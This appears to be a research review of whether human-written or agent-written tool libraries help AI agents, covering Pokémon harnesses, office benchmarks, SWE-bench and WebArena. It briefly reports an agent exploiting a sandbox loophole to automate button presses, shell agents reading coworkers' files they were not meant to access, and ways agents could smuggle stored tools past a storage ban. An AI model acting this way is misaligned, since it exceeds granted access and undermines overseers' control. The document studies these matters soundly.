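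*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 with the hand-written specialists. For the next game, Yellow Legacy, the developers removed them and provided general functions for defining a sub-agent, running code and editing a notepad. The model then built its own path-finders and battle advisers. It completed Yellow Legacy on hard mode in August 2025 and Crystal in November. According to the paper, nobody told the model to build these tools, although the name of one function it was given, define_agent, fairly strongly suggested doing so.

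This history is anecdotal evidence about who writes better tools. Each game had its own difficulties, and people who watched the livestream kept rewriting the main prompt and the basic functions as the agent played. On the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the developer asks readers not to treat the project as a benchmark and acknowledges interventions during the first run. At most, the project shows that an agent with mostly self-written tools could finish games of this kind.

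The agent kept editing its tools throughout Yellow Legacy, and most of the edits went to a few components for navigation and battle. A human author in its place would have had only a few tools to maintain, but would have had to keep revising them. The agent also found a loophole in its sandbox that let it press buttons automatically, and it turned this into a general tool for entering sequences of buttons. This was harmless in a children's game, but in other work, a person who controls the library would want to see such a tool before the agent could use it again.

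Comparisons between companies' models are weaker still. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, an essay from the time of these runs, reports that Gemini was well ahead after about 68,000 actions, compared with about 215,000 for Claude. But Gemini had detailed text labels for what was on the screen and a text version of the map. *Research Notes*, an informal account of three models playing Pokémon Red, also found that progress depended heavily on the tools and harness they were given.

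### The nearest thing to a three-arm test

Karten and colleagues followed the livestream project with a controlled experiment on Pokémon Red and Emerald. It had three kinds of harness:

- The minimal harness provided the screen, a text map of the visible area, the buttons and a general prompt.
- The expert harness was hand-made, with specialised sub-agents, a path-finding program, a damage calculator, a chart of which types of Pokémon beat which, and a list of objectives.
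- The self-refining harness started as the minimal one. At regular intervals the same model that was playing read its recent moves, looked for signs of trouble such as walking in circles, and edited its prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory. The game continued from the same point after each edit.

Each condition had at least three runs, and the main score was the number of button presses needed to reach set milestones, 11 in Red and 9 in Emerald. The self-refining harness needed far fewer presses than the minimal one and closed "a majority of the gap" to the expert harness. It still fell short mostly in long battles and in gyms with a lot of dialogue.

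That is enough to roughly estimate the retained share, R. Suppose the minimal harness takes 10,000 presses to reach a milestone and the expert harness takes 6,000. To close more than half of the gap without overtaking the expert harness, the self-refining harness must take between 6,000 and 8,000. The expert harness therefore saves 4,000 presses and the self-refining one saves between 2,000 and 4,000, so R lies between 1 and 2. On this measure, people would keep the whole gain and might add to it.

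Part of the expert harness's lead, though, may come from better information rather than better writing. The harness came with objectives that people had selected, while the self-refining agent could not consult the game's underlying code or the schedule of milestones.

*Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton thesis, points the other way. It compared five harnesses in 24-hour runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The self-made harnesses matched or beat the expert one up to about 80% through the benchmark, which would put R at or below 1 for that stretch. The thesis's method is very similar to that of Karten and colleagues, some of whom also work at Princeton, so the two results may not be independent. Their disagreement suggests that good human and self-made harnesses differ so little that the choice of milestones or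 the version of the expert harness could reverse which one does better.

This holds only for a strong model. On Emerald, Karten and colleagues also recorded how much of a longer list of 31 milestones each model completed, and what the run cost:

| Model | Minimal harness | Self-refining harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, in the best variant |
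| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13% at similar or higher cost |

For Pro, the self-written material mainly made the run cheaper, much as Voyager's library had saved iterations. Flash-Lite did worse with its own material. Its S fell below N, so the retained share is not meaningful. In *EvolvingBrain*, the weakest model benefited most, but that model, Qwen3.8-27B, could already do more than half of its tasks unaided, while Flash-Lite could do a fifth. A model probably needs a certain level of skill before its own notes help it.

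Both projects also tested what happens when a self-made harness stops changing. In the thesis, starting from an earlier run's harness sped up the early game by as much as 20%, but frozen harnesses did worse as the game became harder. On Red, Karten and colleagues found that an inherited harness that kept changing was faster than a new one at every milestone. People who maintain a fixed library would have the same problem, since their work may change from month to month. But the proposed safety design lets people keep revising the library, and the result would depend partly on how quickly they do so.

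None of these game studies compares all three arms while changing only the library. The Pokémon experiment comes closest, but its arms also differ in prompts, sub-agents and memory, so its R applies to whole harnesses. Two-arm results can still put an upper bound on how much performance the safety design would lose. In the worst case, the human-written skills are useless and the agent scores the same as it would without a library, a loss of S − N. Any human-written skill that helps reduces this loss. In the recent Minecraft results, the worst-case loss is about 5 to 15 pp, depending on the model. In Voyager's new-world test, it was one failure in 12 attempts and, on most tasks, between a quarter and two thirds more iterations.

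## Coding and office agents with a command line

The small model in Odyssey depended on its library because it could rarely write a working program. A strong model with a command line can write almost any tool it needs during a task. A stored library, whether written by a person or by the agent, is then useful only if it is better than the tools the model would write on the spot.

*Is Bash All You Need?*, a September 2026 study by Mak and colleagues, is the best test of this so far. They gave two models the same office tasks through five interfaces, three of which make up a three-arm test.

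### Five interfaces for the same work

The models were Anthropic's Opus-4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both at their default reasoning settings. The task text, the basic prompt and the stopping rule stayed the same, and only the means of acting changed:

- Tool-only: the agent calls functions from a catalogue that people wrote. Each function has a fixed name and typed inputs, and the agent can't run any code of its own.
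- Bash: the agent has a shell and nothing else.
- Bash+Tool: the agent has the shell and the catalogue.
- Bash+Synthesis: the agent has the shell and a folder that survives from one task to the next. It works through the tasks in sequence, and its prompt encourages it to save reusable programs in the folder.
- Programmatic tool calling (PTC): the agent writes Python programs that can loop over the catalogue's functions and combine them, but can do nothing else.

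Bash is the no-library arm (N), Bash+Tool has the human-written library (H), and Bash+Synthesis has the self-growing one (S). All three include the shell, which is necessary for a fair comparison.

TheAgentCompany, the first of the two benchmarks, simulates a software company. Its 174 tasks involve a chat service, a file store, a code host and a project tracker, and the agent can message 17 simulated coworkers. In one task, the agent checks résumés in the file store against hiring requirements posted in the chat. The benchmark had no catalogue, so Mak and colleagues built one with 60 functions, 54 for the four services and six for files. The score is the share of checkpoints the agent passes, weighted by effort.

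APEX-Agents divides its 480 tasks equally between banking, consulting and law. Most require a written answer based on a folder of files, and some require a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The benchmark supplies a catalogue of 20 functions. A language model grades the work against a list of criteria.

These are the scores in per cent, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus-4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus-4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
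|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-only | 44.9 (38.7–51.0) | 45.3 (39.3–51.3) | 41.1 (37.4–44.8) | 39.8 (36.1–43.4) |
| PTC | 52.9 (46.8–59.1) | 45.1 (39.2–51.2) | 40.1 (36.5–43.7) | 37.8 (34.2–41.5) |
| Bash | 69.4 (63.7–74.9) | 67.1 (61.4–72.7) | 48.5 (44.9–52.2) | 44.6 (40.8–48.3) |
| Bash+Tool | 67.2 (61.3–73.0) | 66.3 (60.3–72.2) | 47.2 (43.5–50.8) | 45.5 (41.8–49.3) |
| Bash+Synthesis | 67.1 (61.2–72.7) | 66.4 (61.0–71.8) | 46.9 (43.3–50.7) | 45.9 (42.2–49.7) |

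### An apparent gain of 22 points

On TheAgentCompany, with both agents running Opus-4.8, the one with the human-written catalogue scores 44.9% and the one with the self-growing library scores 67.1%. The difference is 22.2 pp, and the intervals are far apart. If these were the only two agents tested, the results would suggest that agents write far better libraries than people do.

But the second agent could also run any code it liked. The Bash agent could too, but it stored nothing, and it scored 69.4%. Replacing the catalogue with a shell therefore added 24.5 pp, and letting the agent accumulate tools then lowered the score by 2.3 pp, so the whole apparent gain comes from code execution.

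GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern on this benchmark, gaining 21.8 pp from the shell and losing 0.7 pp from storage. Opus-4.8 does too on APEX-Agents, gaining 7.4 pp from the shell and losing 1.6 pp from storage. Only GPT-5.5 on APEX-Agents gained from both, by 4.8 pp from the shell and a further 1.3 pp from storage.

Pairing the results task by task gives a more precise estimate. Across both models, the persistent folder changed the score by an average of −1.6 pp on TheAgentCompany (95% interval −3.6 to +0.3) and −0.2 pp on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +2.0). Adding the human-written catalogue to the shell did no better, changing the scores by −0.6 pp (−3.0 to +1.9) and −0.2 pp (−2.4 to +1.9), respectively. These averages count every task equally, so they don't exactly match the differences between scores in the table.

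The retained share R is not meaningful here because S − N is about zero. Dividing GPT-5.5's two small gains on APEX-Agents would give an R of 0.7, but both gains are well within the margin of error. The gap H − S is more informative. It is about 1 pp on TheAgentCompany and zero on APEX-Agents, so the choice of author made almost no difference.

### What the agents stored

The agents did use their folders. This is what they made and how much of it they used again:

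| Benchmark and model | Tools created | Used at least once | Used on a later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus-4.8 | 21 | 19 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus-4.8 | 32 | 29 | 14 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

About half of the tools that Opus-4.8 wrote helped with a later task or were at least used in one. Agents called a self-written tool in 228 of the 348 task-model pairs on TheAgentCompany and in 559 of 960 on APEX-Agents. The lack of a gain is therefore not simply due to agents ignoring their libraries.

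A better explanation is that the stored programs were easy to write again. On TheAgentCompany, ten of the fifteen most used programs did jobs that the human-written catalogue already covered. The most used, owncloud_dav.py, appeared in 122 pairings and handled files in the company's file store, for which the catalogue had 15 functions. The programs that agents wrote on their own were quite similar to the human-written tools, and neither helped much because the model could write the same few lines whenever it needed them.

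Reusing stored code also did not make calls more reliable. With Opus-4.8, about 95% of calls succeeded whether the agent reused a tool or wrote new commands. With GPT-5.5, reused tools failed more often. On APEX-Agents, 80.1% of calls to reused tools succeeded, compared with 86.2% of new commands. Most of that difference came from calls that the tools rejected because the agent supplied the wrong arguments. An agent that reuses its own program many tasks later has to work out how to call it.

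On TheAgentCompany, the agent scored lower on average with the library than with Bash alone, whether or not it called a stored tool. The gap was 0.6 pp on tasks where it called one and 3.7 pp on tasks where it called none. The tasks without a call account for about three quarters of the small overall deficit. Their lower scores may be due to the extra instructions in the prompt, or to chance.

Storage didn't save much work either. Opus-4.8 used 6% fewer tokens on TheAgentCompany with its folder than without it, but token use rose by 10% to 30% in the other three combinations. Voyager's library, by contrast, made the agent faster.

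This result is limited to agents that stored programs rather than written advice about how to do a kind of job. Most failures on APEX-Agents were omitted requirements, misapplied professional rules and wrong figures, which a text-extraction script does not prevent. The libraries were also small, and each model seems to have gone through the tasks in only one order. A longer run of more repetitive work could produce a different result.

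### Why the shell made such a difference

Gaps in the human-written catalogue partly explain the difference between interfaces. None of its 60 functions for TheAgentCompany can run a program, so a Tool-only agent asked to repair code could not test its repair. The six file functions read, list and write files, including three Office formats. The difference between interfaces was widest in software engineering and narrowest in corporate law, which fits this explanation. Tool-only agents failed mainly by leaving work unfinished or running into access errors.

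A shell also lets the agent combine steps. On TheAgentCompany, a typical shell call contained four commands, whereas a catalogue call performs one operation and returns the result to the model. Tool-only agents on this benchmark repeated an identical call 16.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for Bash agents. Opus-4.8 cost $1.20 per task with the catalogue and $0.37 with the shell.

Combining steps through loops and batching can't be the main reason for the shell's advantage, though, because PTC allows that too. PTC programs, which are restricted to the catalogue, scored 3.5 pp above single calls on TheAgentCompany (0.8 to 6.2) and 1.5 pp below them on APEX-Agents (−3.9 to +0.9). The shell's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from what the agent can access.

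Companies train their models heavily on Bash, whereas Mak and colleagues built the restricted Python environment themselves. On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of PTC calls succeeded, compared with 92.1% of Bash calls. The difference might well be smaller if models were trained equally on both, but nobody has yet run that comparison.

The Bash agents used search programs, web clients, and Python and its packages, all of which people wrote over several decades. The shell is in effect by far the largest human-written library in the study. "No library" in this experiment means only that nobody had prepared anything specially for these tasks.

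### From hand-made tools to a bare shell

Research on coding agents reached a similar conclusion less directly. Most of it uses SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug and the project's code from that time, and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that a shell alone was not enough and that models need an interface designed for them, just as programmers prefer a good editor to raw commands. They kept the shell and added a few tools. A search command listed matches only if there were 50 or fewer, and otherwise prompted the model to narrow its search. A file viewer displayed 100 lines at a time. An editor checked the syntax of each change, discarded changes that would break the code, and displayed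 the result.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of 300 tasks, and a comparable agent with only a shell solved 11.0%, a difference of 7.0 percentage points. Both agents had received a worked example. Without it, they solved 16.3% and 7.3%, a difference of 9.0 points. The paper's introduction gives a larger improvement, 10.7 points, because it compares SWE-agent with the example to the shell agent without it. Human-written tools helped a weak model a good deal in both matched comparisons.

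The design of the tools mattered as much as whether people supplied them. Yang and colleagues tried a search tool modelled on code editors, which displays matches one by one. The agent paged through every match until it ran out of budget, and the score fell to 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no search tool at all. Displaying whole files instead of 100 lines reduced the score to 12.7%. A carelessly designed fixed library can be worse than none, even when, as here, the design works well for human programmers.

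A year later, the same group released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and no tool except bash. The group wrote in its documentation that much of the earlier emphasis on special interfaces had become unnecessary as models improved. SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms.

Scores from February 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had checked, mostly support that view. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a compilation of published results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 78.2% with SWE-agent's tools and 77.8% with only a shell. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0% with the tools and 68.4% with only a shell, a difference of 7.6 pp. For most of the other models listed, the difference was between 2 and 5 pp. Human-written coding tools plausibly helped stronger models less, and the strongest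 hardly at all, though compilations like this can hide differences in set-up.

### Tools that last for one task

Live-SWE-agent is a coding agent that makes throwaway tools while it fixes a bug. It consists of mini-SWE-agent plus instructions for creating tools and a reminder after every step to look back and consider whether a tool would help. Xia and colleagues mention saving useful tools for later tasks only as future work.

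Live-SWE-agent has no library in the sense used here, so it is not evidence for self-growing libraries, although it often appears alongside them.

The agent writes familiar tools. One of its search programs skips irrelevant folders, displays the lines around each match and stops after 20 matches, which makes it very similar to the search command that SWE-agent's developers designed by hand. The agent wrote about three tools per task on average, many of them editors and search programs that differed only slightly between tasks.

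On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it outscored the plain shell agent with every model tested:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 pp |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 pp |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 pp |

The ablations make it less certain that the tools themselves produced this gain. On 50 tasks with Sonnet 4.5, the plain agent solved 62%. With the instructions on tools but without the message after each step, it solved 64%, or one more task, although it wrote almost as many tools as with the message (2.9 per task compared with 3.3). Adding the message raised the success rate to 76%. Regularly reviewing its progress might help an agent even if it never wrote a tool, and Xia and colleagues did not test the message on its own. The 50-task subset also overstates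 the gain, which was 14 percentage points there but 4.8 on the full set.

Making their own tools can make weak models perform worse. GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 tasks because it got stuck in loops of tool-making. Flash-Lite had a similar problem with the notes it wrote while playing Pokémon.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.8% with tools it wrote on the spot and 43.6% with SWE-agent's human-written ones. That difference, about 16 tasks, could easily be chance, since the rule of thumb for paired results gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. On 60 tasks from Verified, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0%, and the best of three agents that permanently rewrite their own code between tasks solved 56.7%. Those agents keep their changes from one task to the next, at great expense (one run of the Darwin-Gödel Machine cost about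 $22,000), but a lead of five tasks out of 60 is weak evidence about whether keeping the changes is worthwhile.

Newer results suggest that even writing tools during the task may no longer help the best models. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (Score)* lists April 2026 scores of 76.2% for mini-SWE-agent and 74.6% for Live-SWE-agent, both with Claude Opus 4.5.

### Why SWE-bench Verified now carries little weight

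Most of these coding results come from *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark that has largely fallen out of use. The simplest reason is that models now solve nearly all of its tasks. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, and the next two models scored above 96%. All three used mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a bare shell, so adding a library could raise the top score by at most 3 percentage points. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

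Those scores are also suspiciously high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. For example, some tests require a function name that the task description never mentions, so they reject correct repairs. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the faulty ones, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass honestly.

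Memorization is the most likely explanation. The bugs and their fixes are public, and every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some of them. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact fix for a task, including the line numbers, when it had the task's identifier and no other information about the task.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than doing the work well. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers of the projects would have rejected many of the passing repairs they reviewed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

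SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to replace it, but scores on the new benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

These faults shrink the measured difference between two tool libraries. A model that remembers a repair will solve the task with any set of tools, and a model whose correct work is rejected by a test will often fail with any set, so both kinds of task produce ties. This may partly explain why the benefit of SWE-agent's tools has shrunk. The older result with GPT-4 Turbo is less affected, since a model that solves 11% of tasks can't be remembering many answers. TheAgentCompany and APEX-Agents leave much more room for improvement, which is one reason to give the office study more weight.

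### OpenSage and an ablation that removes two things

A bare shell does not give the best results on every benchmark. *OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which agents create their own tools and sub-agents, and tests it on CyberGym, where an agent must construct an input that triggers a known security flaw in a C or C++ program. The agents started with a substantial human-written toolkit that included a debugger, programs for tracing how data moves through code, and fuzzers, which feed a program many altered inputs until one crashes it.

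On 300 of these tasks, Li and colleagues replaced the whole tooling system with a plain terminal and reported a substantial drop in performance. This removed both the human-written toolkit and the agent's ability to create and register tools, so the drop could be due to losing either one or both. Li and colleagues explain that separating the two would have taken considerable work, because the toolkit depends on the same management software as tool creation and is unusable in practice without it.

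Two more arms would separate the effects of the human-written toolkit and the agent-written tools. In one, agents would have the toolkit but couldn't add to it. In the other, they could create tools but would start without the toolkit. The available counts only suggest an answer. Agents wrote 39 tools over the 300 tasks, including fuzzers for particular file formats. If each tool was used only on the task it was written for, at least 261 tasks involved no agent-written tool, and any large drop would have to come mostly from losing the human-written toolkit.

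Two differences may explain why a plain terminal did badly here and so well in the office study. These agents ran on GPT-5, which is older than the two models in the office study. The tools also differed in how hard they were to replace. An agent can write a file-download script in a minute, but it can't rebuild a mature fuzzer or a code-analysis system during one task. Human-written tools probably add most when they contain years of work and least when they wrap something the agent could do in a few lines.

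### What a ban on the shell would cost

A company that worries about what agents carry from one task to the next might forbid stored tools, or it might go further and take away the shell. The office study allows a separate estimate for each rule, in percentage points of score, averaged over both models:

| Rule | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the shell, forbid stored self-written tools | +1.6 (−0.3 to +3.6) | +0.2 (−2.0 to +2.4) |
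| Forbid the shell, allow single calls to the catalogue | −24.6 (−29.0 to −20.6) | −6.2 (−8.7 to −3.6) |
| Forbid the shell, allow programs over the catalogue | −21.2 (−25.5 to −17.0) | −7.7 (−10.2 to −5.2) |

The first row compares Bash with Bash+Synthesis, and the other two compare each restricted interface with Bash. Forbidding storage caused no detectable loss, and the intervals make a loss of more than about 2 percentage points unlikely. When the shell was forbidden, the loss was between 6 and 25 percentage points. The size of that loss also depends on the catalogue, so better human-written functions, such as one that runs tests, would probably reduce it.

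Myopia requires only the first rule, so a safety case for removing the shell has to rest on other dangers, such as what an agent might do with the shell during the task. For example, while Mak and colleagues were developing the experiment, some agents with a shell read the simulated coworkers' files when they were supposed to contact the coworkers.

Keeping the shell makes the ban on storage harder to enforce, because emptying one folder is not enough. An agent that can run any command can leave a script on a shared drive, a note in the company wiki or a comment in a code repository, and a later agent may find it. The harness would have to start each task in a fresh environment, and people would have to treat anything that reaches shared systems as a possible addition to the library. The researchers recommend the shell only where a company can isolate it. Where security rules forbid open-ended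 execution, they recommend restricted programs that use tools from an approved catalogue. A company with such rules incurs the loss shown in the bottom row, whether or not its agents are myopic.

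## Web, robot and engineering agents with ready-made functions

Office agents with a shell had little use for ready-made functions because they could reach the files and services directly. Agents in other fields often have less access. A web agent clicks and types on pages designed for people, and a robot can do only what its control software allows. A ready-made function may provide something these agents can't easily write themselves, so a human-written library has a better chance of helping them.

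### Three libraries for the same websites

WebArena simulates five websites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, a map and a copy of GitLab, where programmers store code. Lou and colleagues tested three existing web agents on the benchmark's roughly 770 single-site tasks. They ran each agent with and without its library, using five models.

Hybrid-Agent has a human-written library of more than 2,000 application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program send requests straight to a website's server instead of using its pages. For example, one request to GitLab returns a list of people who have asked to join a project.

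Models wrote the libraries in SkillWeaver and WALT. For SkillWeaver, GPT-4o explored the sites, and its successful attempts became more than 400 Python functions that operate the browser. A second model, o3-mini, helped with the later stages. WALT has only about eight functions per site. One of them sorts search results by changing the page's address. GPT-5-mini probably wrote them, since it is the default model in WALT's code.

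These are the success rates on WebArena without and with each library, averaged over the five sites:

| Model | Hybrid-Agent, human-written APIs | SkillWeaver, functions by GPT-4o | WALT, functions by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% (+13.4) | 39.2% → 37.4% (−1.8) | 52.9% → 50.9% (−2.0) |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% → 38.9% (+19.6) | 26.0% → 27.3% (+1.3) | 46.2% → 46.0% (−0.2) |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% → 22.5% (+12.4) | 11.0% → 13.1% (+2.1) | 24.4% → 28.6% (+4.2) |
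| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2% → 42.7% (+16.5) | 32.8% → 30.4% (−2.4) | 44.5% → 46.6% (+2.1) |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% → 31.2% (+14.6) | 23.6% → 22.9% (−0.7) | 35.3% → 40.2% (+4.9) |

The human-written APIs helped every model a lot, while the model-written functions made little difference. The rule of thumb for paired results gives a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points for a difference on this many tasks, so chance could explain most of the changes in the last two columns. The clearest exceptions are WALT's gains for GPT-5-nano and Mistral.

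The advantage of the human-written APIs was much smaller on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks depend on images. The APIs added 3.4 to 8.2 pp on the two sites where Lou and colleagues tested them. On those sites, GPT-5-nano gained 5.5 pp from the human-written APIs and 7.2 pp from WALT's functions. Lou and colleagues had to adapt Hybrid-Agent, originally a text-only system, to handle images, which may have limited its performance.

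### Access and harness quality

These libraries differ in more than who wrote the functions. The human-written APIs reach the server directly, while the model-written functions work through the page and can fail when a button moves or two buttons have the same label. The office study had a similar problem with the shell, where better access at first looked like better tools. An agent with the API documentation might also write good server functions, and people could write functions that operate the page. Lou and colleagues tested neither, though testing both would separate the effects of authorship and access.

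The harnesses also differ in quality. All five models scored 1.8 to 7.3 percentage points higher in WALT with no tools than in Hybrid-Agent with the human-written APIs. Someone choosing a complete system from this table would therefore pick WALT, even without its library.

The APIs may help partly by compensating for how poorly Hybrid-Agent presents the page. It gives the model a long, often redundant text description, whereas the other two harnesses provide a shorter description and a screenshot. When Lou and colleagues added screenshots to Hybrid-Agent and ran GPT-5 on two sites, the gain from the APIs fell from 10.9 to 6.0 pp on the administration site and from 18.8 to 16.0 pp on the forum. Most of the gain on the forum remained, so the APIs probably do add something valuable, but 13.4 pp probably overstates what they would add to GPT-5 in a better harness.

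For the same reason, the table can't provide a proper retained share. Dividing Hybrid-Agent's gain by WALT's gives about 3 for both GPT-5-nano (12.4 / 4.2) and Mistral (14.6 / 4.9). WALT's functions produced no gain for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so those models have no meaningful ratio. Even the two usable ratios compare gains from different harnesses, and neither model wrote the functions it used.

### How often the agents used their libraries

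The human-written library also seems to have had better coverage. Agents called at least one function in 89% of tasks with Hybrid-Agent, 79% with SkillWeaver and 55% with WALT. With Hybrid-Agent, they combined two or more functions in about half of the tasks and succeeded in 41.2% of those, compared with 27.5% for SkillWeaver and 32.1% for WALT.

SkillWeaver's results show why a function call is weak evidence that a library covers a task. Its agents used functions in almost four out of five tasks but gained almost nothing. Many of the functions perform long, specific procedures, such as searching for a product and marking it as on sale, and a large part of the library went unused. A plain search function is useful for many more tasks, and the agent can decide what to do with the results. Lou and colleagues therefore recommend simple functions that combine well, which are also easier for people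 to write and check.

All three libraries, however, increased the number of tokens the agents used. Hybrid-Agent's increased it most, because its agents have to search through hundreds of functions per site. These agents also took more steps per task with the APIs than without them. Only WALT's small library reduced the number of steps.

### Strong writers and weak users

The model-written functions helped some models and not others. Lou and colleagues conclude that functions transfer ability from a stronger model to a weaker one, and that they reliably help only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the model that wrote them. In WALT's harness, GPT-5-mini wrote the functions, and without tools it ranked second to GPT-5. The three models below it gained from the functions on both benchmarks, while GPT-5 lost a little on both and GPT-5-mini itself had mixed results. In SkillWeaver,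 where GPT-4o wrote the functions, only GPT-5-nano was clearly weaker than GPT-4o, and only it gained on both benchmarks.

To test this, they kept the user the same and changed the writer. They had GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 each write a SkillWeaver library for the administration site and a WALT library for the forum:

| Writer | Administration site: GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | Forum: GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
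|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 43.4% | 25.3% | 9.9% | 47.4% | 38.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 37.7% | 31.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8% | 29.7% | 16.5% | 39.5% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 31.3% | 17.6% | 48.2% | 43.0% | 29.8% |

Stronger models generally wrote better libraries, and GPT-5-nano gained from every library. On the forum, both larger models did much worse with functions from GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini than with none. A poor library can therefore make a capable agent perform worse, whoever writes it.

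Four of these cells are the most relevant to a self-growing library because the model used functions it had written itself. GPT-5 gained 1.1 pp on the administration site and 0.8 pp on the forum, or about three tasks in total. GPT-5-mini gained 4.4 pp on the administration site and lost 5.3 pp on the forum. If recent models gain about this much from their own web functions, there is hardly any gain for people to preserve.

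The rule that a library helps only when a stronger model wrote it is probably too strict. GPT-5-mini gained 3.3 percentage points on the administration site from GPT-4o's functions, although GPT-5-mini is the better model in that harness. GPT-4o also gained from its own library in SkillWeaver's original experiment, though o3-mini was involved too and might explain that gain if it was the better programmer. A safer conclusion is that a library helps when it contains something the model using it lacks.

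That would also explain why the human-written APIs helped GPT-5 about as much as GPT-5-nano. Being more capable doesn't give a model access to the server, so even a strong model benefits from functions that provide it.

Results also depend on whether the library is written as code or text. Lou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite SkillWeaver's functions as steps in plain language. GPT-5 did better with these instructions than with the functions or no library, while GPT-5-nano did better with the functions. GPT-5 could presumably skip or correct a bad step in the instructions, whereas a function runs the same way every time. Since GPT-4o's knowledge slightly hurt GPT-5 as code but helped it as text, a comparison between human-written and model-written libraries should use the same form for both.

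### SkillWeaver's original claims

The original results for model-written web functions were much more favourable. In *SkillWeaver*, Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o explore each site for 160 rounds before the test. In each round, it either practised a skill it had proposed or tested one it had already written. A language model judged whether each attempt succeeded, and successful attempts became functions. The agent then used the finished library on WebArena's tasks, which it had not seen during practice.

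With a function library, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 22.6% to 29.8%, a gain too large to be chance. On 57 tasks from four live websites, it rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, or by about nine tasks. With the same library, GPT-4o-mini improved from 9.2% to 14.1% on WebArena.

Some of the percentages in the paper are inconsistent. One passage gives GPT-4o's relative improvement on WebArena as 39.8%, but that is the figure for the live websites. The improvement calculated from the WebArena success rates is 32%. For GPT-4o-mini, the text gives 54.3% and the table 45%, while the improvement calculated from the average success rates is 53%.

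Whether weaker models benefit more also depends on the measure. GPT-4o-mini had the larger relative improvement because it started so low, but it gained only 4.9 pp, compared with GPT-4o's 7.2 pp. Its normalized gain was also smaller, at 0.05 compared with 0.09. According to Lou and colleagues, WALT had reported that stronger models benefit more, so the earlier evidence was already mixed.

### Comparisons with human-written workflows

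Zheng and colleagues compare their results with those of SteP, a web agent that uses workflows that human experts wrote for particular websites. SteP scored 33.0%, 3.2 pp above GPT-4o with skills it wrote itself. GPT-4o did better on the administration site (25.8% against 24.0%) and the map (33.9% against 30.0%), but each of these leads is only three or four tasks. SteP was ahead by about 10 pp on the shop and GitLab and by 9 pp on the forum.

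SteP, which uses the human-written workflows, is a different agent from the one that writes its own skills, and the comparison doesn't include SteP's score without the workflows. Its lead could therefore come from the workflows or from the rest of the system. If both agents had started from GPT-4o's 22.6%, the workflows would have added 10.4 pp and the self-written skills 7.2 pp, a retained share of 1.4.

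Agent Workflow Memory, another web agent, has the same problem and a second one. It writes its routines in plain language, and Zheng and colleagues point out that it learns either from annotated demonstrations or while working through the test questions. When it learns from the test questions, comparing its score with SteP's would be fair only if the people who wrote SteP had also seen those questions.

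A better comparison in the same paper tests one agent with self-written functions and with human-written APIs. Zheng and colleagues report that the two did about equally well on the forum and the shop, but the human-written APIs did better on GitLab and the map. The self-written functions raised GPT-4o's score on all four sites. R would therefore be about 1 on the forum and the shop, and above 1 on GitLab and the map. Both conditions use the same harness, although the human-written APIs still have the advantage of direct access to the server.

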